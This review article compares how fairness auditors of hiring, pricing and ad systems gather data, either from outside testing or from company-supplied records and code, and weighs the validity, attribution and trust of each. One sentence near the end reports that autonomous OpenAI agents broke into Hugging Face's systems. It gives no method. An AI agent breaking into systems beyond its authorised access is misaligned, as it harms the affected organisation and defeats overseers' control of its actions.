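# Fairness audits of deployed machine-learning systems: outside data collection and direct company access compared

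## What a fairness audit measures and how auditors get their data

A fairness audit is a structured test of whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. Auditors test systems that companies already use, such as software that screens job applications, sets insurance prices or decides who sees an advertisement. Academics, journalists, regulators, consultancies and companies' own staff all conduct these audits. Some collect a system's outputs from outside, through pages and interfaces open to any customer, while others work from data, code or records that the audited company gives them.

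A large employer might use software to score job applications, sending those above a cut-off to a recruiter and automatically rejecting the rest. An outside auditor who wants to know whether the software treats women worse than men cannot see the scores, but she can submit test applications. She writes pairs of résumés with matching degrees and work histories, puts a typically male first name on one and a typically female name on the other, sends both to the same vacancy and notes which applicant hears back. This is a paired test, which compares two inputs that differ only in a marker of group membership. An auditor invited by the employer would more likely ask for deployment records, which are the company's stored decisions about real people and the inputs that produced them. For the hiring software, these would be last year's applications, their scores, the recruiter's decisions and, if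 the employer recorded it, each applicant's sex.

An outside auditor who submits paired résumés knows exactly how the two in each pair differ, and the company did not choose them. But the applicants are fictitious, the auditor can submit only some hundreds of applications where the employer has tens of thousands, and a rejection may come from the recruiter rather than the software. An auditor invited by the employer can examine the software's scores for large numbers of real applicants, but depends on the employer for all of the data.

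Auditing from outside is the older of the two methods. According to Penn HCI's teaching slides, *AI Auditing*, researchers first sent fictitious applications to human employers, then automated the test, and began auditing software in about 2010. In an early example from the slides, Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google showed ads hinting at an arrest record 25% more often for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Some researchers still use the word "audit" only for this kind of outside testing. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, quoted in Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), defines an AI audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals of that system". Others also use the word for work inside the firm. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites a five-stage procedure by Raji and colleagues for organisations that audit their own systems,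 with access to the design documents and the engineers.

### The measures

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women. Suppose also that 50 people in each group could do the job, and the software rejects 5 of those men and 15 of those women.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people selected ÷ people who applied, within one group | men 0.60, women 0.42 |
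| Impact ratio | a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group | 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70 |
| Demographic parity gap | highest selection rate − the group's selection rate | 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18 |
| Error-rate gap | one group's rate of a given error − the other group's rate of the same error | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 for wrongful rejections |

The four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a reason for scrutiny, so this tool would fall below the threshold. The ratio and the gap use the same two numbers but can give different impressions. A tool that passes 99% of men and 80% of women has an impact ratio of 0.81, which meets the threshold, although it rejects women at twenty times the rate of men. A tool that passes 6% of men and 4.2% of women has a ratio of 0.70, which fails the threshold, although the gap is less than two percentage points.

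The precision of an audit also depends on sample size. With 100 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap runs from roughly 4 to 32 points. With ten in each group, chance alone could easily produce a ratio of 0.67, with six men and four women passing. Small samples are a much bigger problem for an outsider, who has to do work for each test, than for an auditor with a year of records.

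To calculate error rates, an auditor must know who could really have done the job, as well as who passed. In the example, the software wrongly rejects more of the able women than of the able men, and wrongly passes more of the unsuitable men (15 of 50) than of the unsuitable women (7 of 50). *Access Denied* (2025), a study of how the quality of audit data affects fairness measures, uses data that include the true outcome for each prediction (the ground truth) and people's protected attributes. These are characteristics, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Many companies do not record them, so auditors use a proxy, such as a first name to infer sex. Ground truth is even harder to get in hiring, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them.

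The result of a fairness audit can depend on which measure the auditor chooses. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found a racial disparity in false positives that disadvantaged Black defendants (recounted in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026). The developer answered that the score was calibrated, meaning that the same score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues checked both claims with an auditing tool and were able to validate both.

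The algebra behind this is short. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of those flagged as high-risk who do reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a score has the same positive predictive value in two groups but the groups have different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. Better data would not remove this conflict, so an auditor has to say which measure matters, and why, before using the results as evidence for or against a company.

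A paired test and a set of deployment records also measure different things, even when the auditor applies the same formula to both. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice falls more harshly on one group, regardless of intent. A paired test holds qualifications fixed, so a gap within the pairs isolates the effect of the name. With deployment records, the auditor compares men and women as they actually applied, including any differences in experience. A tool that never reads names but penalises career breaks could pass the paired test and still show an impact ratio of 0.70 in the records.

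The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing in the United States because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, intends to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that contain it. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives the agency's projected dates as November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the rescission to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, and the Justice Department has issued an opinion that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The EEOC had already taken down a 2023 document that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a report by the law firm Seyfarth. The underlying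 statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, does not change, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it. Another National Law Review article describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ across groups, and the method works with or without an official threshold of 0.8.

Some systems set prices or deliver ads rather than select people. For an insurance pricing system, auditors compare the prices that otherwise identical customers receive. For ad delivery, they compare the make-up of the audiences that different ads reach. As with systems that select people, auditors choose a quantity, compute it for each group, and compare the results.

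### The routes to data

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gave the field an early taxonomy of five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, scraping a site, impersonating users with programmed accounts ("sock puppets"), and recruiting real users as testers. Bandy's later review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), left out user surveys and found that direct scraping was the most common method. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) kept user surveys and added audits through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) gives the fullest account of current practice and also covers methods that need the platform's support.

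These lists sort audits by technique. Sorting them by how much the auditor depends on the company gives the following order.

| Route | Who chooses the inputs | Who controls the outputs | Are the people real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | The auditor picks pages and search terms, little else | The company, through its live site | Often, as in public profiles |
| Automated test accounts | The auditor | The company, through its live service | No |
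| Paired tests | The auditor | The company, through whichever service the auditor tests | Usually not |
| Comparison sites | The auditor, within the site's form | The companies making offers, and the site's operator | No |
| Direct queries | The auditor, within the company's form | The company, through its own website | No |
| Commercial API | The auditor | The company, through the version it sells | Either; the auditor decides |
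| Records that users donate or request | The users, by using the service | The company creates the records; users decide what to pass on | Yes |
| Audit API | The auditor, within limits the company sets | The company, through an interface it runs for auditors | Depends on the design |
| Company-prepared aggregates | The company, sometimes by agreement with the auditor | The company, which computes the figures | Usually, but visible only as totals |
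| Deployment records | Real applicants or customers; the company picks which records to export | The company | Yes |
| Code or models | The auditor, if the code runs | The auditor, on the copy the company supplied | Only if data come with it |

The order of the table is rough. For example, a paired test is more a way of designing inputs than a channel, and an auditor can run one through test accounts, a direct query or an API. The rows differ in whether the company knows who is asking. In the upper rows, it serves the auditor as it would anyone else, unless it detects the test. With an audit API, aggregates, records or code, the company prepares the material for an auditor, which it could use to fairwash the system, meaning to make it look fairer to the auditor than it is for users.

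Scraping means writing a program that collects what a site displays. It scales well, but each site needs its own code, which a change of layout can break. Harpenau and colleagues add that many sites forbid scraping in their terms of service and that the legal position remains uncertain despite some rulings in researchers' favour. A scraper also records only what is on the page, not how the page would differ for another person.

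Auditors can collect data with test accounts. They create artificial users with chosen traits, let them click and watch, and compare what each one receives. The difficulty is making the accounts behave like people. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), earlier test accounts either stayed passive once they had a profile or acted in generally unrealistic settings. The study's own accounts run on a language model that reasons about each item on a live platform, in the role of a persona drawn from survey data. The model has its own biases, so the study compares runs of the same persona, which cancels the biases to the extent that they are the same in both runs. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, points to another weakness in the literature, which concentrates on a few platforms, on English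 and on oversimplified users.

A comparison site shows offers from many companies for one customer profile. An auditor of insurance prices can use one to cover a whole market with little effort. Filling in the site's form twice, with a single detail changed, produces two lists of prices. However, the site's operator decides which insurers' offers the auditor sees and in what form.

An auditor can pay for a commercial API, or use a free tier, and send inputs with a program. This takes less work than scraping, but Harpenau and colleagues warn that the auditor then relies on the company for the breadth and quality of the data. She must either trust that the API returns what the live system would show or find a way to check. Harpenau and colleagues also describe "repurposing", in which auditors use functions built for customers. The usual example is the statistics that platforms give advertisers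 about who saw an ad.

Auditors can also get data from users. *FairFare* (2025) presents a tool that lets ride-hailing drivers donate their trip and pay histories, so labour organisers no longer have to collect and analyse screenshots by hand. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, used people's right under UK and EU data-protection law to request their own data. OpenSCHUFA used the same right to study a German credit score. Such data covers real decisions about real people, but volunteers may not resemble other users. Harpenau and colleagues also note that differences between real people rarely support a causal claim about one trait, because people differ in many other, unobserved ways.

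The types of access further down the table require the company to agree, or a court or regulator to compel it. One of these, an audit API, gives auditors information that customers can't get. Harpenau and colleagues describe a design by Imana and colleagues for ad platforms and similar services. The auditor supplies trial content and a list of users of known race or sex. The platform runs its own algorithm to score how relevant the content is to the users in each group, then adds random noise under a technique called differential privacy, which limits what the result can reveal about any one person. The auditor receives only the distribution of noisy scores for each group. With typical privacy settings, the audit needs a sample about four times as large as it would without the noise.

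That design returns aggregates, which are enough to calculate an impact ratio if the auditor trusts the count. They are less suited to explaining why a gap exists, because the auditor needs individual records to split the groups again by experience, region or job. *Access Denied* mentions that Koulish and Evans used labelled individual records, obtained through court orders, to audit the risk assessment that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses. Companies that worry about privacy sometimes propose synthetic records, artificial rows that imitate the statistics of the real ones. Harpenau and colleagues report that these did not give reliable audit results in at least some cases.

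Code is in principle the most complete evidence, but the Ada Lovelace Institute observes that effects are hard to see in code and that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of a platform works. Harpenau and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone has written misconduct into the code explicitly. Disparities more often emerge when the system processes data, so to find them an auditor needs to run the model as well as read its code. Auditors can sometimes examine code without an invitation from the company. *A Code-Level Audit of X* worked from outside the company with a partial codebase, and it lists the points where the analysis stopped because there were no engineers to ask or settings to inspect.

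According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have full access to a system's workings ("white-box" access), trusted third-party auditors have restricted access ("grey-box"), and outside researchers have access only to inputs and outputs ("black-box"). But a company that pays for its own audit can choose which algorithm the auditor examines and how much information to share, as Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, pointed out in 2022.

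### Where direct queries fit

In a direct query, the auditor enters test inputs on a company's own website, such as an invented driver's age, address and car on an insurer's quote page. This counts as outside collection because the auditor doesn't ask for permission. The company has no say in which profiles she tries, but she sees only what any visitor sees, and the site may block her or its terms may forbid the test.

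For attributing prices to a firm, a direct query is closer to company access than a comparison-site query is. The insurer quotes the price on its own page, and no comparison site selects the offers or reformats the answers. If two profiles differ only in a protected attribute or a proxy for it, and the price differs each time the auditor repeats the test, the auditor can attribute the difference to that insurer's online quotes. Deployment records also tie decisions to a firm, but they cover its actual customers, while a direct query covers only the profiles the auditor thought to try.

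A test account on TikTok also has this property, because everything it receives comes from TikTok. The distinction matters most in markets where an outsider can reach the same firms either through an intermediary or one at a time. An auditor can cover more firms per hour through the intermediary but gets a clearer answer about each firm from its own site.

Even then, the company named on the website may not be the source of a disparity. An outside auditor who submits paired résumés through an employer's careers page queries the system directly, and a consistent gap in replies shows a disparity in that employer's hiring process. But if the employer bought its scoring software from a vendor, the gap could come from the vendor's model, the cut-off the employer set, or the recruiter who read the remaining applications. The auditor would need the scores to tell these apart.

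## Three views on where audit data should come from

Researchers disagree about where auditors should get their data. Some want auditors to collect the data themselves, because a company that helps with an audit also gains some control over it. Others think the most important evidence is inside the company and that auditors should press for access to it. A third group wants auditors to have both kinds of data so they can check one against the other. The positions overlap, and several researchers have written in support of more than one.

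### Collecting data without the company's help

The best-known advocate of outside collection is Christian Sandvig, a co-author of the early taxonomy of audit designs. Sandvig went to court over a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, that made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. In March 2020, after four years, a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. In a talk the following year, discussed by Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024) in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, Sandvig called for a broader "right to audit". Under this right, the law would explicitly allow researchers to test computer systems, and companies could not use their terms of service to forbid it. Sandvig considers the 2020 ruling too narrow because companies can still threaten to sue, and many researchers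 could not afford to defend even a case they would win.

Sandvig's argument about harm relies on a comparison with older audits of human decision-makers. In the early 1970s, pairs of observers posing as couples visited 25 US apartment houses and told the same story about themselves. Landlords told 80% of the white pairs that an apartment was available, but fewer than half of the minority pairs. The landlords had not consented and lost time to false enquiries. Social scientists and courts still accept such studies, partly because there is often no other way to document discrimination. Sandvig reasons that a large platform would barely notice a researcher's test accounts, while a biased algorithm can affect far more people than a biased landlord. Urman and colleagues object that this leaves out the platform's other users, who may come across fake posts or offensive test content. The strength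 of that objection depends on the test, since entering an invented driver on an insurer's quote page, for example, doesn't bother other customers.

The landlords also didn't know that anyone was testing them, which is a large part of the appeal of auditing from outside. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) collected evidence from other fields on how much this matters. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients thought the hospitals were cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, although announced visits could be better at finding organisational problems.

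An outside auditor also doesn't have to agree on the scope of the audit with the company or ask permission to publish. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates from interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit reviewed the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue managed the publicity and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Pymetrics, another hiring vendor, helped frame the questions its auditors asked.

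Payment can influence auditors too. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. These studies are about pollution and supply chains, but an algorithm auditor who hopes for repeat business has the same incentive to be lenient. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), organisations paid by the audited company still carry out most third-party audits of algorithms.

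Advocates also value outside data collection because other people can repeat the work. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* requires an adversarial audit, one done without the company's cooperation, to be transparent and public. Anyone with the same test profiles can run them again, although a different result may only mean that the system has changed. Outsiders usually can't check audits that rely on confidential records. Raji and colleagues describe an analysis of the accounting firm PwC's monitoring, which found that PwC's audits had missed several major violations. According to the analysis, this was partly because managers had screened the information and interviews that auditors received. The analysis also noted that confidentiality had kept other researchers from verifying PwC's work.

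The main objection is that outsiders can only test systems they can reach. According to Urman and colleagues, independent audits are common for social media and search engines but rare in hiring and banking, where outsiders often have no technical means of running tests. They overstate the problem for governments when they write that independent audits of algorithms used by the state do not exist because they are impossible without the agencies' data. Koulish and Evans used an agency's own records to audit a US immigration risk score. Eticas audited VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, after failing to obtain its database. It used public records of homicide victims and worked with a civil-society organisation to reach women who had experienced such violence. Still, the first audit needed official records, and the second had to work with a subset of the cases.

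Eticas accepts much of the objection. Its guide states that adversarial audits do not aim to be comprehensive or conclusive and can take place only once a system is in use. They are meant to find instances of bias, prompt developers to address them and help regulators ask the right questions. That is a reasonable defence of outside audits as a way to detect problems, but it doesn't help much when a company denies the problem or nobody outside it can query the system.

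Urman and colleagues also argue against relying on companies' permission because companies decide who gets it. When they helped students apply for access to Twitter's former research interface, Twitter rejected some applications and immediately approved others that were virtually identical. Meta made possible a study of Facebook's feed in which all 19 outside researchers worked at US institutions. But outside collection is unequal too. A tenured professor can usually count on the university's lawyers, while a junior researcher on a temporary contract or a visa may not be able to risk a dispute with a large company.

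### Working from the company's own data

An outsider can't learn from paired résumés how many women applied to an employer last year or how many of those women the software rejected. To calculate real selection rates, an auditor needs the system's decision on every applicant and each applicant's group, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Usually only the company has the full list of decisions, including rejections.

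Direct access to a company's data lets an auditor measure selection rates directly, but it gives her only a partial view of wrongful rejections, because even the company never learns how the people it rejected would have turned out (the selective labels problem).

*Access Denied* attributes many disputes over audit methods to limited access, including the dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk score. Better records would prevent some arguments about samples and missing variables, but the main COMPAS dispute was over which fairness measure to use, and better records would not have settled it.

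#### Finding the cause of a disparity

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for looking inside the system in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside audits of the most advanced AI models mostly consisted of sending inputs and reading outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that no auditor can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones the auditor picks. A system could pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't examine the parts of a system separately to find out, for instance, whether a filter or the model behind it caused a rejection.

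"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" calls for both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the model's documentation, training data, development methods and the company's own test results. If the documentation showed that the people who labelled the training data were not representative, for example, an auditor would know which biases to look for and where they might have come from.

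Much of their evidence concerns rare failures, such as inputs designed to make an image or language model misbehave. A fairness audit usually measures an average difference between groups, which is easier to do from outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much internal access helps with this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and measured the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. They then trained neural networks to estimate that gap from 4 to 100 queries, using either the predictions alone or the classifier's internal layers as well.

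With the larger estimating networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

This weakens the case for opening the model merely to measure a gap, but not the case for deployment records. The simulated auditor could draw up to 100 queries, half from each group, from the same population used to define the true gap. Unlike the company, a real outside auditor often doesn't know who applies.

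Internal access mattered much more when Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest company that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Their detector did no better than chance with the predictions alone, but it improved as they revealed more of the model's internals. The classifiers were small, with five inputs each, so the numbers may not carry over to a commercial hiring system, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

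#### Searching for a less discriminatory model

US discrimination law gives auditors another reason to want access. In a disparate-impact case, the claimant first shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The company then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would have met that need with less disparity.

The hiring software from the earlier example, with its 100 male and 100 female applicants, shows how such an alternative can exist.

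| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Able men rejected | 5 | 9 |
| Unsuitable men passed | 15 | 11 |
| Able women rejected | 15 | 11 |
| Unsuitable women passed | 7 | 11 |
| Total mistakes | 42 | 42 |
| Men and women selected | 60 and 42 | 52 and 50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Both models are 79% accurate, but the alternative makes mistakes about different people and almost removes the disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that equally accurate models with different disparities almost always exist. The reduction in disparity can be much smaller than in this invented case, especially if the original model makes few mistakes.

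An outsider would struggle to find such a model because she would need training data, computing power and knowledge of how the company built its system. Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have a legal duty to search for one, since they already compare many candidate models during development.

Their main example is Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants and voluntarily accepted an independent monitor. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's input variables, adjusted the training settings, and found several alternative models with less disparity. The monitor counted an alternative as good enough if its performance fell within the uncertainty range of Upstart's own performance measure.

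Upstart rejected the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would make its models too inaccurate. The work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Direct access gave the monitor evidence that no outsider could have obtained, but the monitor had no power to make Upstart act on it.

Laufer and colleagues also point out that a claimant who receives both the data a company used to develop its model and the company's later decisions could propose a rule that is useless for new applicants. The rule could select exactly the successful people in the first dataset and everybody in the second, giving it perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they kept aside, but Laufer and colleagues note that a court has no such data. They conclude that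 a court must judge whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, partly by looking at how complex it is.

Cen, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, tried to reduce the access a claimant needs. Their method estimates the lowest prediction error a model could achieve at each level of disparity, a curve known as the Pareto frontier. If the company's model is far from the curve, a less discriminatory model with similar performance should exist. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits a formula to the results and uses it to estimate the curve for a model as large as the company's.

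She still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. All but the test data must come from the company, though this is far less than the whole model or dataset. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data and for one measure of fairness, demographic parity. The method also shows that an alternative should exist without producing one. Black and colleagues report that a claimant cannot rely on a hypothetical or speculative alternative. A judge might therefore want to see an actual model.

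#### Objections to relying on access

Companies object that access exposes trade secrets and personal data. Google, lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, although later results from Goyal and colleagues partly support it for measuring a fairness gap. To address the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through a restricted interface, or work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

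Auditors object instead that the company still chooses what to hand over. *Access Denied* warns that a company can supply poor data, claim credit for transparency and leave its disparities hidden. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that even full access to a model is insufficient if nobody has vouched for the material's authenticity. Supporters of access generally reply that the law should entitle auditors to whatever the audit requires. That is a good answer in principle, but most auditors don't yet have such a right.

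### Using each source to check the other

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a middle position. They want companies to let auditors query their systems, at a minimum, and to grant further access when the audit question requires it. They start with queries mainly because an auditor can attribute the resulting evidence to the system itself. A biased output is direct evidence about the model, while biased training data may not produce a biased model. Queries also work on very different kinds of software and don't require the company to reveal its code. But they can't show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

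Cen and Alur decide how much more access to request by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor might presume that the company complies with the law, set an acceptable risk of wrongly accusing it, and then work out what evidence would be strong enough to reject the presumption. Tying the request to a particular question makes it harder for the company to dismiss it as a fishing expedition. However, Cen and Alur assume that the company grants the queries. A company that knows which queries come from an auditor could answer them differently, so the auditor would also want some outputs collected without the company's knowledge.

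Comparing two data sources can reveal a problem without explaining it. Suppose the employer's records show an impact ratio of 0.95, but women in an outsider's paired test hear back much less often than men. The employer may have left out some applications, the invented applicants may not resemble the real ones, or the recruiter may be treating people differently after the software has scored them. The auditor would need more evidence to determine the cause, but with either source alone she might not have known there was anything to investigate.

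Raji and colleagues proposed institutions that would give independent auditors this kind of access without making them dependent on the company. They surveyed audits in fields such as finance, food and medicine and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. For AI they suggested the following:

- A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay.
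- An oversight board would set standards and vet auditors, following the example of the US board that has supervised the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal.
- Auditors would get access through controlled channels. The US standards agency NIST already tests face-recognition models through a special interface, so companies don't have to hand them over.
- Professional rules would limit auditors' legal liability, and an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor could lose accreditation.
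- A register would hold audit reports and release at least summaries, publicly or to approved readers.

Four years later, auditors still lack most of this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who can examine their models and how, and that researchers who test them without permission risk legal threats or loss of access. Goyal and colleagues describe a recent example from AI safety. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

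Several proposals return to the same ideas, mostly for companies that build the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) covers how to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from those who perform it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses legal protection for evaluators as one possible term of their contract with the developer. Such a contract would not help an outsider who tests a hiring tool without the vendor's agreement.

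The most serious objection to official auditors is that somebody has to choose them. Urman and colleagues found opaque decisions and possible bias when companies vetted researchers, and an oversight board could have the same problems. Raji and colleagues want to extend accreditation beyond academics to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups. That would widen the pool but still leave some auditors out, which is a good reason to also protect unaccredited outside testing.

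Cost is another concern. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, and they acknowledge that broad AI audits could be expensive for start-ups. They recommend narrow questions drawn from existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. A narrow audit is cheaper and easier to check, but it may miss problems outside its scope.

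The choice between these approaches depends on four disputed points. The first is whether test inputs or company records show how a system treats real people (validity). The second is whether an auditor can tie a disparity to a particular company (attribution). The third is which systems, people and decisions each approach can reach (coverage). The fourth is whether an auditor can rely on what the company supplies (trust).

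## Validity: whether the data show how real people are treated

Two auditors studying the same hiring tool can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake if one uses paired résumés and the other uses the employer's records. Weaknesses in either kind of data can also make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is, or hide it.

### Why paired tests and records can disagree

Suppose a hiring tool accepts every applicant without a gap in their employment history and rejects everyone else. It ignores names and all protected attributes. In group A, 40% of applicants have no gap, compared with 25% in group B, perhaps because more applicants in group B have taken time off to look after relatives.

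In a paired test, both résumés have the same work history, so the tool accepts both or rejects both. An outside auditor could send a million pairs and find no difference between the groups. In the deployment records, however, the tool accepted 400 of every 1,000 applicants from group A and 250 of every 1,000 from group B, an impact ratio of 250 ÷ 400 = 0.625.

A little algebra shows how the two results fit together. Let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the shares of each group's applicants who have profile x, and let f_A(x) and f_B(x) be the tool's acceptance rates for applicants from each group with that profile. Then

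selection gap = Σ p_A(x) × [f_A(x) − f_B(x)] + Σ [p_A(x) − p_B(x)] × f_B(x).

The sum containing f_A(x) − f_B(x) is the treatment part, which compares people with the same profile. A paired test estimates this part, using the auditor's mix of profiles instead of the real one. The other sum is the composition part, which arises because the groups have different mixes of profiles. In the employment-gap example, the treatment part is zero and the composition part is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

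The two parts can also cancel out. For example, if 50% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified, another tool could accept all the qualified applicants from group A but reject one in six of those from group B because of their names.

| | Employment-gap tool | Name-penalty tool |
|---|---|---|
| Group A accepted | 40% | 50% |
| Group B accepted | 25% | 50% |
| Impact ratio in the records | 0.625 | 1.00 |
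| Paired test with acceptable résumés | 100% and 100% | 100% and 83% |
| Treatment part | 0 | 8.3 points |
| Composition part | 15 points | −8.3 points |

An auditor who looked only at selection rates would pass the name-penalty tool. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns about such cases, where a model's biases cancel out in the totals but individuals still face different rules.

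Paired tests and impact ratios bear on different legal claims. A difference in a paired test is evidence of disparate treatment, while an impact ratio of 0.625 is evidence of disparate impact, which the employer would have to justify. A paired test that finds no difference doesn't rebut a disparate-impact claim, and equal selection rates don't excuse rejecting a qualified applicant because of her name.

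Group totals alone can support a claim about outcomes. *Access Denied* describes a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud. The investigators couldn't query the model or see its inputs. They had only a confusion matrix for each group, which is a table counting the system's correct and incorrect decisions. Their analysis still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

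An auditor with individual records can also estimate the treatment part by comparing applicants with similar qualifications. Ferrara developed a version of this for rankings whose scoring rule is secret. It removes what legitimate, job-related features explain, then tests whether the ranking still depends on group membership. But the auditor has to decide which features are legitimate. If she adjusts for employment gaps in the first example, the whole disparity disappears. The gaps account for the disparity, but the rule may still be unjustified.

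An outside auditor could discover the rule by adding employment gaps to some of her résumés, then use survey data on career breaks to estimate the rule's effect on each group. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the people in the survey resemble the people who apply to this employer.

### Weaknesses of data collected from outside

An outside auditor's test profiles may not resemble real people. If a tool penalises women only when they are borderline candidates, a test with excellent résumés will miss it. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, point out that a name can suggest both ethnicity and social class, so when a tool treats two names differently, the auditor may not know which trait mattered. They recommend identity markers that occur naturally, because implausible ones can distort estimates of the bias users would encounter. But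 realistic tests make it harder to keep everything else constant, since people from different backgrounds also phrase the same request differently.

Tests on fresh accounts can also miss the effects of personalisation, because those accounts have no history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, evenly divided among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The users pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers, which the researchers compared with answers from each company's API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but in 35% of answers to real users.

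API answers can therefore be a poor guide to what users see, but greater variety doesn't mean that any group got worse answers. Personalisation may not explain all of the difference between APIs and chat websites. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) still found differences after turning off memory and chat history. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat websites and the closest matching APIs. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs.

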